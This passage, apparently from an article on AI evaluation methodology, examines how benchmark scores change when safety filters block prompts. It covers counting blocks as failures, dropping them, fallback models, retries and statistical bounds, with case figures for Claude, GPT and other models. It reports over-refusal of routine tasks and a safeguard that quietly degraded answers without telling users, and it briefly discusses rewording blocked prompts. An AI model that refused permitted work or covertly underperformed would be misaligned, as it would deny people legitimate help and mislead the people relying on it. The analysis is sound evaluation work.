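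A model that refuses nothing can also have a low harmful rate. Show-o, an older open model, had a harmful rate of 0% and an average risk score of exactly 1.00 when answering questions about images, so it must have answered every prompt harmlessly. GPT-5's harmful rate on the same task was 5.5%, but its average risk score was only 0.42 because it refused so many prompts. Dropping refusals would raise GPT-5's harmful rate and leave Show-o's unchanged. But Show-o may have been too weak to do what the prompts asked, and Lee and colleagues warn that readers cannot tell from risk scores alone whether a model is safe or fails to follow instructions.

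## Counting a blocked prompt as a failure

Scoring a blocked prompt as zero, or as a loss in a side-by-side comparison, gives every system a result for every prompt, so dropped prompts can't bias the comparison. But the score then depends on how often a system answers as well as on how good its answers are.

### The coverage formula

Suppose a benchmark has *N* prompts, and a system answers *n* of them with an average score of *s*. The other prompts add nothing to its total, so its average over the whole benchmark is

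(*n* × *s* + (*N* − *n*) × 0) / *N* = (*n* / *N*) × *s*.

The fraction *n* / *N* is the system's coverage, which means that

score on all prompts = coverage × score on answered prompts.

When blocked prompts count as failures, a system that answers every prompt and gets 60% right scores the same as one that answers 62.5% of the prompts and gets 96% of those right. Readers can't tell from the score alone that the first system needs a better model and the second needs a more permissive filter.

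The formula also works for win rates when only one system has blocks. In the earlier 1,000-prompt example, B answered 88% of the prompts and won 52.3% of those, so its win rate over all prompts was 46.0%. If both systems have blocks, A's win rate is

*b* × kept + *a* + ½ × *z*,

where *b* is the share of prompts that both systems answer, *a* the share that only A answers, and *z* the share that neither answers.

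### The case for scoring blocks as zero

Zero is the natural score for a blocked prompt when a comparison measures the service delivered, because the user gets an error code and no picture, even if the model could have drawn it well. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) score AI security agents this way. They even count six connection and provider errors against one model, MiniMax M3, to measure the whole deployed system.

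Scoring blocks as zero also removes an incentive to block hard prompts, as long as zero is the lowest possible score. Suppose a model would get 90% of 60 easy questions and 20% of 40 hard ones right, for an overall score of 62%. If its owner blocks all the hard questions, per-model dropping raises the score to 90%, but counting the blocks as failures lowers it to 54%.

That protection can fail when a test penalises wrong answers more than missing ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that combines nine tests of language models. The test of factual knowledge contributes 10% of the index through accuracy and 5% through a low rate of hallucination, or false statements. A blocked question earns no credit for accuracy, but it produces no false statement either. A hallucination measure could therefore reward blocking unless the evaluator has a rule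 to prevent it.

### How much of the score comes from the filter

The main objection is that the score may reflect the filter more than the model. Kassianik and colleagues tested models on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges, with three runs per challenge. They ended a run at the first refusal their software detected, whether a filter block or a trained refusal, and scored the run as a failure. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs before using any tools, so it scored 0%. On BOTS v1, where models investigate recorded attacks as a defender would, it earned 88.4% of the points.

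Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 show how refusals can reverse a ranking. The team tested them before and after OpenAI verified its account:

| Model | Refused, out of 117 runs | Score with refusals as failures | Score on the other runs | Score after verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 87% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 99% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 100% | 87.2% |

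Before verification, Luna scored highest and Sol lowest. The order was reversed both on the runs without a refusal and in the later test. Kassianik and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled experiment, since the dates and OpenAI's systems may also have differed. All three models lost 12 to 14 points on BOTS v1 between the two tests, so something other than Cybench refusals probably changed too. Even so, Sol's 78-point rise is hard to explain without the refusals.

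Sol's perfect score on the other runs is also misleading. It covers only 11 runs, and the team labelled a Cybench run as a refusal only if it had failed. A run in which the model tried a challenge, got stuck and apologised could therefore be labelled a refusal, which would remove an ordinary failure from the other runs. The coverage formula would still give the right total but split it wrongly between coverage and skill. To avoid this, an evaluator has to identify blocks without looking at whether the run succeeded.

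Refusals also distorted the cost figures. Sol refused 91% of the work, and its refused runs ended almost immediately, so all 117 runs cost only $1.55, or $0.42 per solved challenge. That was the lowest cost per solution among the models in the main Cybench comparison.

### Justified blocks

Scoring a blocked prompt as zero also treats every block as a mistake. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on two sets of biology tasks. The 61 routine tasks came from published research, and one resembled work on snake antivenom. The other 46 were fictional requests that concealed a hazard, such as one to produce a protein that turns out to be a toxin.

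Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and most refusals came from the companies' filters. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the 16 combinations. A benchmark that contained only routine tasks and scored refusals as zero would therefore tend to favour the systems that refuse the fewest hazardous requests.

Wintermute and colleagues hold that even an ideal system can be right to refuse the routine tasks in some settings. They argue that a public assistant should be stricter than a restricted service for verified scientists, so the same block could be reasonable in one and excessive in the other. An evaluator who scores a blocked prompt as zero has implicitly chosen a standard for how strict the system should be.

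In some tests, zero is the best score, so including refusals can make a model look better. When Kashif and colleagues put trained refusals back into their bias audit, the measured bias fell. Without the refusals, one automatic judge flagged answers about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans. With them, the ratio fell to 2.03, even though the model refused far more of the prompts about North Koreans. The judge usually rated polite refusals as unbiased, so refusing more prompts about a group made the model's treatment of that group appear fairer.

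### EnigmaForge

The objection about justified blocks is weak when the prompts are harmless, as they appear to be in *EnigmaForge*. In this September 2026 benchmark, a program generates logic puzzles and hides the clues in invented letters, receipts and logbooks. A solver proves that each puzzle has exactly one solution and that every clue is necessary. The model must work out the facts, such as whose mark is on a crate, and then take the action the documents' rules require.

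The 600 puzzles come from 120 families of five, and each family appears in three forms. The explicit form includes the question, the implicit form leaves the model to discover it, and the formal form states the underlying logic. Twenty-five models attempted all 600. The main table ranks them by fact F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's stated facts that are correct with the share of the correct facts that it states.

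Filters blocked many attempts by four Claude models: 155 for Sonnet 5, 176 for Opus 5, 206 for Fable 5 and 585 for Fable 5.1. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered every puzzle, so neither the testing software nor a rule common to all Claude models can explain the blocks. Opus 5's filter blocked all 120 formal puzzles but only 56 of the other 480, or about 12%.

The published figures confirm that unanswered puzzles score zero. Fable 5.1 scored 0.91 to 1.00 on the 14 puzzles it answered. With zeros for the other 586, its overall score would be between 0.021 and 0.023, and the published score is 0.023. Dividing each model's score by its coverage therefore gives its average on the puzzles it answered. The new ranks below leave out Fable 5.1 because 14 puzzles are too few.

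| Model | Published F1 | Published rank | Answered, out of 600 | F1 on answered puzzles | New rank | Main cause of missing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.966 | 1 | 600 | 0.97 | 2 | None missing |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.906 | 6 | 550 | 0.99 | 1 | Network |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.669 | 19 | 445 | 0.90 | 9 | Filter |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.633 | 21 | 565 | 0.67 | 23 (tied) | Network |
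| Kimi K3 | 0.628 | 22 | 443 | 0.85 | 13 | Network |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.625 | 23 | 393 | 0.95 | 3 | Filter |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.573 | 24 | 424 | 0.81 | 18 | Filter |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.023 | 25 | 14 | 0.99 | – | Filter |

GLM-4.7 Flash, Kimi K3 and Fable 5 are adjacent in the published ranking, with almost the same score. GLM-4.7 Flash answered nearly everything, but not very well. Kimi K3 did better on the puzzles it answered but lost a quarter of its attempts to network failures. Fable 5 answered two-thirds of the puzzles extremely well, and its filter blocked almost all the rest.

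One of the benchmark's test programs, which only copies out facts that the documents state directly, scores 0.737. If Fable 5 had averaged only 0.737 on the 207 puzzles it didn't answer, its overall score would have been about 0.88, enough for ninth place.

But Fable 5's average of 0.95 doesn't establish that it is the third-best model. That average covers 393 puzzles, while GPT-6 Sol's covers all 600, and most models succeed less often on the larger puzzles. The form of the puzzles may also matter, since Opus 5's average includes no formal puzzles, which could be easier because the model doesn't have to extract the logic from a story. A fair comparison with Fable 5 would score every model on the same 393 puzzles, which is possible because *EnigmaForge* includes a record of every attempt.

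*EnigmaForge* describes the scores of heavily filtered models as lower bounds and warns that counting refusals as failures gives a benchmark a "hidden filter-survival axis". Its table mixes scores that count refusals as failures with scores that exclude them. Fable 5.1 scores 1.7% on task success, which requires every fact and the final action to be correct, and 71.4% on "earned decisions", a very similar measure. The first figure matches 10 successes out of 600 puzzles, and the second matches 10 out of the 14 it answered.

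A separate table of failures is also confusing, because some of its rows add up to more than 600. Opus 5, for example, has 176 filtered attempts, 424 answered ones and 35 invalid ones. The first two numbers already add up to 600, so the invalid responses must be among the answered ones. Another test program, which only repeats the story, has 600 answered attempts and 600 invalid ones.

That program scores exactly zero. If all invalid responses score zero, Opus 5's average on its valid answers alone would be about 0.88, compared with 0.81 when the invalid ones are included. These zeros are a fair part of the model's score, unlike the filter's zeros, because Opus 5 replied, but not in a form the grader could use.

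Without the invalid responses, three rows add up to less than 600. GLM-5.3 and GLM-4.7 Flash are each one attempt short, and MiniMax M3 is three short. These gaps match the share of attempts in which each model used up its thinking budget before answering, so the missing attempts are probably not filter blocks or network failures.

### Network failures

All 157 of Kimi K3's missing answers are network failures. Fable 5 lost a similar number of attempts, but retrying would probably recover only Kimi K3's answers. The zeros Kimi K3 gets for missing answers mostly reflect its connection during the test. Reliability matters to customers, but an evaluator would do better to measure it separately and over a longer period.

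Network failures can also be related to difficulty. GPT-6 Astra's 50 failures were most common on the hardest puzzles, perhaps because longer answers give a connection more time to break. When Astra had to discover the question itself, its success rate fell from 98% to 57% at that level. Scoring the failures as zero makes Astra seem bad at hard puzzles, while dropping them would inflate its average by removing many of the hardest puzzles. Repeating the failed requests avoids both errors.

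Artificial Analysis treats failed requests and blocked questions differently. It retries a failed request up to 30 times, manually reviews any that still fail, and doesn't publish results affected by persistent failures. If every available interface to a model blocks a question, the block may lower the model's score. Artificial Analysis considers this effect immaterial, which may be true of its own tests, but the effect on *EnigmaForge* was very large.

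*PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of security testing, also reran refusals instead of counting them as failures. This affected only 6 of 648 runs, so it can hardly have changed the results. With Fable 5.1's block rate on *EnigmaForge*, the same rule could require very many reruns, and some prompts might never get through.

### StoryEval's mixed rule

An older video benchmark combined dropping blocked prompts with scoring them as zero. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your World Simulator a Good Story Presenter?*, introduced StoryEval, a set of 423 prompts that each describe two to four events, such as putting an elephant into a refrigerator. They tested 11 video models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which events each video showed.

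Some results were missing because a video model refused the prompt. Hailuo, for example, sometimes refused to show children's faces. Other results were missing because GPT-4o refused to judge the video. One prompt described a chef slicing vegetables and tossing them into a salad, but some models' videos showed the knife and hands tangled together, and GPT-4o apparently misclassified this as self-harm.

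Wang and colleagues removed a prompt if several models had no result for it, and otherwise scored each missing result as zero. They give the threshold for removal as more than two models in the main text but at least two in the supplement. In both versions, they ignore failures by ModelScope, an early model with no result for more than 50 prompts.

They also published each model's non-response rate, the share of the remaining prompts for which it had no result. The rates ranged from 0.0% for Open-Sora 1.2 to 7.8% for ModelScope. Readers can therefore use the coverage formula to remove the effect of the zeros. CogVideoX-5B, for instance, scored 16.4% with a non-response rate of 5.2%, so it averaged 17.3% on the prompts with a result. Correcting all 11 scores this way leaves the ranking unchanged.

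Readers can't make a similar check for the removed prompts. Wang and colleagues started with about 500 prompts but also removed some for other reasons, such as an event's dependence on facial expressions, and they don't say how many they removed for each reason.

The rule also makes one model's score depend on whether other models fail. If Hailuo alone refuses to show a child, it gets a zero, but if enough other models also have no result for that prompt, the rule drops the prompt and Hailuo gets no penalty. Adding more models to the test could therefore raise Hailuo's score without any change to its videos.

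Wang and colleagues justify the remaining zeros by attributing these failures to the video model's quality. This is reasonable when a model draws a knife passing through a hand, but less so when Hailuo refuses to make a video at all. Readers could have told the two apart if the paper had reported separate non-response rates for the video models and for GPT-4o.

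## Letting another model answer the blocked prompt

Instead of dropping a blocked prompt or scoring it zero, an evaluator can send it to a fallback model and grade that model's answer. The score then measures the combined performance of both models. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 with filters that blocked many science and security prompts. Evaluators scored those prompts in different ways, and some published enough detail to compare the results.

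### How Fable 5's fallback works

Fable 5 is the filtered, public version of Claude Mythos 5. In its launch post, Anthropic said that flagged requests, including most requests about biology and chemistry, would go to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. Anthropic expected the filters to flag requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), when a filter flagged a prompt to Fable 5, the web, desktop and mobile apps automatically switched to Opus 4.8 and notified the user. The API returned a refusal unless the developer had set up a fallback. An evaluator who used the API's default settings therefore got no answers to flagged prompts, while one who used the apps got a mixture of answers from both models.

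Even with the fallback on, the substitute answer depends on how the evaluator's script receives replies. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a filter stops Fable 5 partway through a reply, Opus 4.8 continues from the existing text if the script receives the reply piece by piece, but starts over if the script waits for the complete reply. After a switch, later requests in the same conversation may also go straight to Opus 4.8 for about an hour, so Opus 4.8 can end up doing the rest of a long task after one flagged step. If Opus 4.8 is overloaded, the evaluator gets the original refusal.

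Handovers in the middle of a task may be common. In LatchBio's biology tests of Fable 5.1, 40% of the runs that a filter stopped mid-analysis had already opened a common type of biological data file. LatchBio recommends a fallback because it saves the work done so far, but the resulting answer is then partly the work of each model.

Only a filter triggers the fallback, so a trained refusal stays in the results as Fable 5's own answer. According to Anthropic's billing guide, both kinds of refusal carry the same stop reason, and a separate category field identifies the filter. But UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a guide for users of its Inspect framework, states that the API does not report this category once a fallback has answered. The evaluator therefore learns which model wrote the answer but not why the filter fired. Recording the reasons would require a second run without the fallback.

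### The arithmetic of a blended score

Suppose the main model answers a share *c* of the prompts with an average score of *s*, and the fallback averages *f* on the rest. The blended score is

*c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *f*.

Setting *f* to zero gives the score with blocks counted as failures. The difference between the two scores, (1 − *c*) × *f*, is the fallback's contribution.

A special case arises when evaluators compare a model with its own fallback, as many did with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. On the diverted prompts, Opus 4.8 answers for both sides, so neither gains an advantage on average. Fable 5's blended lead is then

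*c* × (its lead on the prompts it answered).

The fallback shrinks the lead over Opus 4.8 but can't reverse it, provided Opus 4.8 does as well when it takes over a task as when it starts the task itself. In a comparison with another company's model, the fallback can reverse the lead, because that model may be much better or worse than Opus 4.8 on the diverted prompts.

A test by Tessl, which sells tools for AI coding agents, shows how the treatment of refusals can change a comparison. Fable 5 refused 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 finished, and Tessl excluded them. On the remaining 917, Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0. Letting Opus 4.8 answer the 26 tasks for Fable 5 would leave the lead at about 0.9 points, because they are under 3% of the total. Counting them as failures would lower Fable 5's score to 90.3. Opus 4.8 would then lead if it had averaged more than about 32 on those tasks,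 which seems very likely given that it finished them. Tessl warned that the near-tie covered only the tasks Fable 5 did not refuse.

### Artificial Analysis and Vals AI

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release with the fallback on, and published a single blended Intelligence Index score of 64.9. This was the highest of any model and about 5 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The fallback handled about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. It handled 9% of tasks on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, but only 2% on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of professional work.

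Fable 5's lead on Humanity's Last Exam does not seem to depend on the fallback. It scored 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8 scored below 46%. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the diverted questions as on the others, it contributed roughly 4 of the 53 points. Without those points, Fable 5 would have scored about 49% and still come first. Fable 5 would have lost the lead only if Opus 4.8 had answered nearly all the diverted questions correctly.

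Vals AI also ran its tests with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports Vals AI's scores under both treatments:

| Score | With fallback | With refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions. Counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* found, even though its overall index barely changed. (Vals AI's own page gives the blended index as 75.15%.)

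The two GPQA scores also put limits on how much the filter blocked. A score of 55.56% is 110 correct answers out of 198, while 93.18% is 184.5, presumably an average over repeated runs. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 74.5 correct answers, so the filter must have diverted at least that many questions. It can't have diverted more than 88, because Fable 5 answered at least 110 itself. The block rate was between 38% and 44%, and Fable 5 was right on at least 89% of the questions it answered.

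An average can hide a drop this large because each test affects it only in proportion to its weight. In an average of ten equally weighted tests, a fall of 37.6 points in one would lower the average by 3.8. The Vals Index fell by only 0.22. Since counting refusals as failures can't raise any other score, GPQA can make up no more than about 0.6% of the index, and probably isn't part of it at all. The small change is accurate for the work the index covers, but a chemistry student who relied on it would badly underestimate how often the filter blocks prompts.

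Some averages have the opposite effect and make a few blocks look more important. In July, MemClaw's *Claude Fable 5 beat everyone and lost* (2026) reported a contest in which four models graded one another's answers to 80 questions. Fable 5 had the highest win rate, 64.2%, but finished third overall after refusing four questions. A win rate counts a blank answer the same as a narrow loss, whereas a mean score also reflects how far the blank falls below a normal answer. If Fable 5 usually earned about 9 out of 10 and a blank earned 0, four blanks would lower its mean by 0.45 points, which is a lot when the leading models are close.

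### Anthropic's own scores

On launch day, the Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* warned that the public might not get the scores in Anthropic's benchmark table, because the filters would send some prompts to Opus 4.8. The warning applies to the Mythos 5 column, which Anthropic produced without the filters, but not to the Fable 5 column, which already includes the filters and the fallback.

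Only four tests in the table have scores for both versions:

| Test | Mythos 5, without filters | Fable 5, with filters and fallback | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

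Judging by the first three tests, the filters seem to reduce performance very little in ordinary programming and computer use. The table has no Fable 5 scores for the main science tests, where the reduction is probably larger. On the hard questions in BioMysteryBench, a biology test, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. Fable 5 passed most biology requests to Opus 4.8, so its users could expect results closer to 40%.

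On Terminal-Bench, a filter fired in 20.9% of Fable 5's 445 attempts, and Opus 4.8 took over those attempts. With Opus 4.8's results included, Fable 5 narrowly beat GPT-5.5, which scored 83.4%. If Anthropic had counted the filtered attempts as failures, Fable 5 could have scored at most 79.1%, below both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

The same figures can be used to estimate roughly whether the filtered model would have done especially well on the blocked tasks, which most evaluations leave open. If Fable 5 matches Mythos 5 whenever no filter fires, as Anthropic says it effectively does, the whole 3.7-point gap between them comes from the 20.9% of attempts that were diverted to Opus 4.8. On those attempts, Opus 4.8 must have scored 3.7 / 0.209 = 17.7 points lower than Mythos 5. Across the full test, it was only 5.3 points behind, so the gap on the attempts that no filter touched would be (5.3 − 3.7)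 / 0.791, or about 2 points.

Dropping the diverted attempts would thus have hidden more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over Opus 4.8. This fits the idea that a filter aimed at a model's most dangerous skills removes some of its best work. The estimate is imprecise because chance could shift the 3.7-point gap by a couple of points. Opus 4.8 may also have done worse because it took over half-finished tasks, in which case the difference in skill on those tasks would be smaller.

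The gap is smaller on GPQA. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's test, less than a point above the blended 93.18% that Vals AI measured for Fable 5. The two companies' set-ups may differ, but a fallback evidently comes close to unfiltered quality when the second model is nearly as good as the first. Anthropic considers GPQA too easy to distinguish between its newest models, which is probably why the substitution lowered the score so little.

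### When there is nothing left to blend

ProgramBench gives a model a compiled program and its documentation, and asks it to write new code that behaves the same way. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter blocks this kind of work, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100%. Dropping the blocked tasks would leave none, and counting them as failures would give Fable 5 a score of zero. A blended score would be the same as Opus 4.8's score, because Opus 4.8 would answer every task.

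Anthropic reported ProgramBench scores for Mythos 5 instead of Fable 5. Mythos 5 passed 84% to 93% of the hidden checks, depending on the number of working sessions, compared with 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8. Reporting Mythos 5 is the most informative choice for readers interested in the underlying model, as long as they don't take its scores as a measure of what the public version can do.

The ARC Prize Foundation's results were missing for an unrelated reason. The foundation tests abstract reasoning with puzzles it keeps secret so that developers can't train models on them. Anthropic had begun keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to help detect misuse, though it said it would not train models on it. The foundation declined to run its verified tests on those terms, but said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. The missing score is therefore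 not evidence that Fable 5's filters blocked the puzzles or that the model would have done badly on them.

### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam reports results both with and without the diverted tasks. Without them, the pass rates were 22.8% for Fable 5, 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. These figures are comparable only if all three models attempted the same tasks. They appear to have done so, because the percentages match 23, 24 and 16 passes out of 101.

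The other figures for Fable 5 fit the same count. Its 17.6% pass rate on diverted tasks matches 3 out of 17, and adding these to the first group gives 26 out of 118, which matches the published composite of 22.0%. A total of 118 tasks is also plausible because the benchmark's current version has 122 reference tasks, according to Snorkel AI, one of its funders.

| Treatment of the 17 diverted tasks | Fable 5's pass rate |
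|---|---|
| Dropped | 22.8% |
| Answered with Opus 4.8's help | 22.0% |
| Counted as failures | 19.5% |

GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% on the full set, so its lead over Fable 5 grew from 1 point to 2 when the diverted tasks were included. Neither lead is strong evidence that GPT-5.5 is better, since a single task is worth about a point and the standard error for 101 tasks is about 4 points. No whole number of passes out of 118 gives 24.0%, so GPT-5.5's score may cover a slightly different set of tasks.

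The evaluators said that Fable 5 had refused about 35% of the tasks, but that share would give a composite of 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%, one point below the published result. The pass rates imply a share of about 15%. The benchmark has two leaderboards, so the 35% may describe a different list of tasks from the pass rates, but this is a guess. According to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, the "Full" version includes tasks that need commercial software, paid services or licensed data, and the "Unlicensed" version leaves them out.

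### Filters that change after release

A score for a filtered system can go out of date even if the model stays the same. The first change to Fable 5 came two days after its release and involved a safeguard that Anthropic had added to limit help with developing rival AI models. Interconnects reported that the original safeguard made Fable 5 less effective on these requests without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity, instead of refusing them or passing them to Opus 4.8.

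An evaluator cannot drop or rescore such answers, because nothing in the results distinguishes them from ordinary poor work by Fable 5. On 11 June, Anthropic replaced this safeguard with a filter that falls back to an Opus model. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI had both published results on 9 June. The safeguard covered narrow subjects, such as building the systems that train large models, so it probably affected few of their test questions.

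Anthropic later suspended all access to Fable 5, then re-released it with stricter safeguards. Mercor, a company that builds tests of professional work, scored the model at 65.5% on a software engineering test at launch (*Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*, 2026) and at 54.8% after the re-release. The lower score cut the model's lead over Opus 4.8 to 9.5 points.

| Mercor test | At launch | After re-release |
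|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration tasks | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, observability tasks | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Almost the entire fall in Fable 5's overall APEX-SWE score came from observability tasks, which involve finding faults from the records that a running system produces. The model is therefore unlikely to have become worse at programming in general, though someone who saw only the overall score might conclude that it had. Mercor attributes the loss to the added safeguards. A filter that mistakes fault-finding for an attack would produce this pattern, although the scores alone aren't enough to show that this happened.

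Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August and released Fable 5.1 in September. The new model seems to have had fewer false blocks in at least one area. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web-programming framework, had given Fable 5 a task worded like a report from a security test, and Fable 5 failed all three attempts. Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the same report. The project cautions that its results come from a small number of runs.

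Vals AI published both treatments for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench. Vals AI reported 85.02% with fallbacks and 79.03% when it counted the 23 fallback-assisted attempts as failures. Out of 267 attempts, these percentages correspond to 227 and 211 passes, which makes it possible to work out the third treatment too:

| Treatment of the 23 assisted attempts | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the assisted result | 227 of 267 | 85.0% |
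| Count as failures | 211 of 267 | 79.0% |
| Drop | 211 of 244 | 86.5% |

Of the 23 assisted attempts, 16 (70%) passed, compared with 86.5% of those Fable 5.1 completed alone. As with Agents' Last Exam, either harder tasks or a weaker model could explain the lower rate. The scoring of fallbacks affected the overall index more here, lowering it from 67.87% to below 67% when they counted as failures.

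A blended score can also change because the fallback has improved. Flagged requests to Fable 5.1 went to Opus 4.8 or to the newer Opus 5. If a new fallback raised the pass rate on diverted prompts from 60% to 70%, and those prompts made up 8% of a test, the blended score would rise by 0.8 points even if the main model had not improved.

The filter's activity is hard to track because evaluators report it in different units. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis found that the fallback produced about 4% of the output tokens, the small pieces of text that models generate. Its earlier figure for Fable 5 was 8% of tasks, and Anthropic's was under 5% of sessions. If the filter stops a long task near the end, the whole task counts as affected, but the fallback produces only a small share of its tokens. The fall from 8% to 4% is therefore weak evidence that the filter became less strict.

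By September, Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5 at 62, down from 64.9 in June. The June index combined ten tests, while the methodology described earlier combines nine, so the revised index could explain the drop even if neither the filter nor the model changed.

Fallbacks are no longer limited to one model. Anthropic's current documentation describes filters of this kind on six Claude models, and the company's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* says many flagged security and biology queries still go to less capable models.

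### Retries and rewording

Some evaluators resend a blocked prompt to the same model. This can raise coverage quickly if the filter's decision varies between attempts, but it achieves nothing if the filter always gives the same result. If each attempt at a prompt has an independent 50% chance of being blocked, four attempts will produce at least one answer about 94% of the time (1 − 0.5^4).

An answer obtained by retrying after a refusal may not be typical of the model. If an output filter tends to block a model's worse pictures, retrying selects the better ones, while a model without a filter is judged on its first. The number of attempts can also depend on the software. In UK AISI's Inspect, one built-in agent gets three retries after a refusal by default and another gets none. A fair comparison would fix the number of attempts in advance and report how often the first one failed.

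Rewording a blocked prompt changes the test more than retrying it does, because the model answers a different prompt. A reworded prompt may still reflect how some people use Anthropic's apps, since users who turn off automatic switching can edit a blocked message and resend it. But if an evaluator rewords the prompt for only one of two models, the comparison mixes the effect of the new wording with the difference between the models. The evaluator would need to give the new version to both models and score it separately from the original.

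## Correcting for blocked prompts and reporting them

A fallback or a reworded prompt produces an answer, but not the one the filter withheld. An evaluator who wants to compare two models without their filters has to estimate the missing results. Statisticians have several methods for this, which differ mainly in what they assume about those results.

In the earlier 1,000-prompt example, B's filter blocked 120 of the 200 people prompts. A won 420 of the remaining 880 prompts (360 ordinary and 60 people prompts), or 47.7%. The evaluator doesn't know that A would have won 51.0% without the filter.

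### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious method assumes nothing about the 120 dropped prompts. The evaluator first counts all of them as wins for B, then counts all of them as wins for A. A has 420 wins in the first case and 540 in the second, so its unfiltered win rate must lie between 42.0% and 54.0%. That range includes 50%, so the winner is undetermined.

Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the general rule. With *k* as the share of prompts kept and *d* as the share dropped,

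*k* × kept ≤ full ≤ *k* × kept + *d*.

The range is always as wide as the share of prompts dropped, so a larger benchmark with the same block rate does not narrow it. If only B has blocked prompts, the upper end equals A's win rate with those prompts counted as losses for B.

Evaluators can narrow the range by assuming more, but Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" warns that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. If the evaluator is confident that A would have won between 40% and 80% of the dropped prompts, the range shrinks to between 46.8% and 51.6%. That range still includes 50%, so either model could be the winner.

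Worst-case bounds are most useful when few results are missing. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a test of AI housing recommendations, lost 3.1% of its 6,840 responses because the software couldn't read them. The losses varied with the identity cue in the prompt, from 2.4% for one name to 4.7% with no cue, so they were probably not random. Even so, one of the main measures had an observed value of 39.0% and bounds of only 37.8% to 41.0%.

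With more refusals, the bounds can be too wide to be useful. *JudgeSense* measures how often a judge gives the same verdict under two wordings of an instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of its calls in a task that used medical passages, so its score could lie anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746.

The bounds also don't account for sampling error. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models predict individual people's answers, applied them to 270 comparisons. The missing answers alone could not have changed the direction of 256 of these, but only 102 had a clear direction after the evaluators also allowed for chance in which people took part.

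Evaluators should choose the worst-case rule before they see the results. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) specified in advance which extreme value would replace each missing number. It reports the results for complete items separately, with their own totals.

### When a drop is too small to reverse a result

The bounds give a simple test of whether dropped prompts could have changed the winner. If the leader won a share *m* of the kept prompts, its lead is safe as long as the share dropped is below

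1 − 1 / (2*m*).

| Leader's win rate on the kept set | Largest drop that cannot reverse the result |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2.0% |
| 52.3% (B in the example) | 4.3% |
| 55% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 16.7% |
| 75% | 33.3% |

Counting prompts is often easier. B won 460 of the kept prompts and A won 420, so A could overtake B only if the filter blocked more than 40 prompts. It blocked 120, so the blocked prompts could reverse the ranking.

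Google's Imagen 3 beat Stable Diffusion 3 in 57.8% of ratings on a set of 1,600 prompts. If this figure covers only the prompts that both models answered, with the same number of ratings per prompt, Imagen 3 would have kept its lead unless filters had removed more than about 216 prompts. This test accounts only for missing prompts, so to account for chance as well, an evaluator could replace *m* with the lower end of the leader's confidence interval.

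An evaluator who grades each answer separately should keep model A's grades on the prompts that model B's filter blocked, so that only B's results on those prompts are unknown. If B's filter blocks 12% of the prompts, the difference in accuracy between the two models on the full set could fall anywhere in a 12-point range. Discarding A's grades on the blocked prompts doubles the range to 24 points, because A's accuracy on them becomes unknown too.

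*EnigmaForge* counts every missing answer as zero, so adding the share of missing answers to a model's published score gives the highest score it could have reached. That maximum is 0.87 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.93 for Claude Sonnet 5. Both are below GPT-6 Sol's 0.966, so neither model would have placed first without its filter. Claude Fable 5 could have reached 0.970, so it might have placed first.

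### Reweighting by prompt type

An evaluator who has labelled the prompts by type can estimate a single figure instead of a range. People prompts made up 20% of the original test but only 9% of the kept set. Restoring the original proportions gives

0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 75% = 51.0%.

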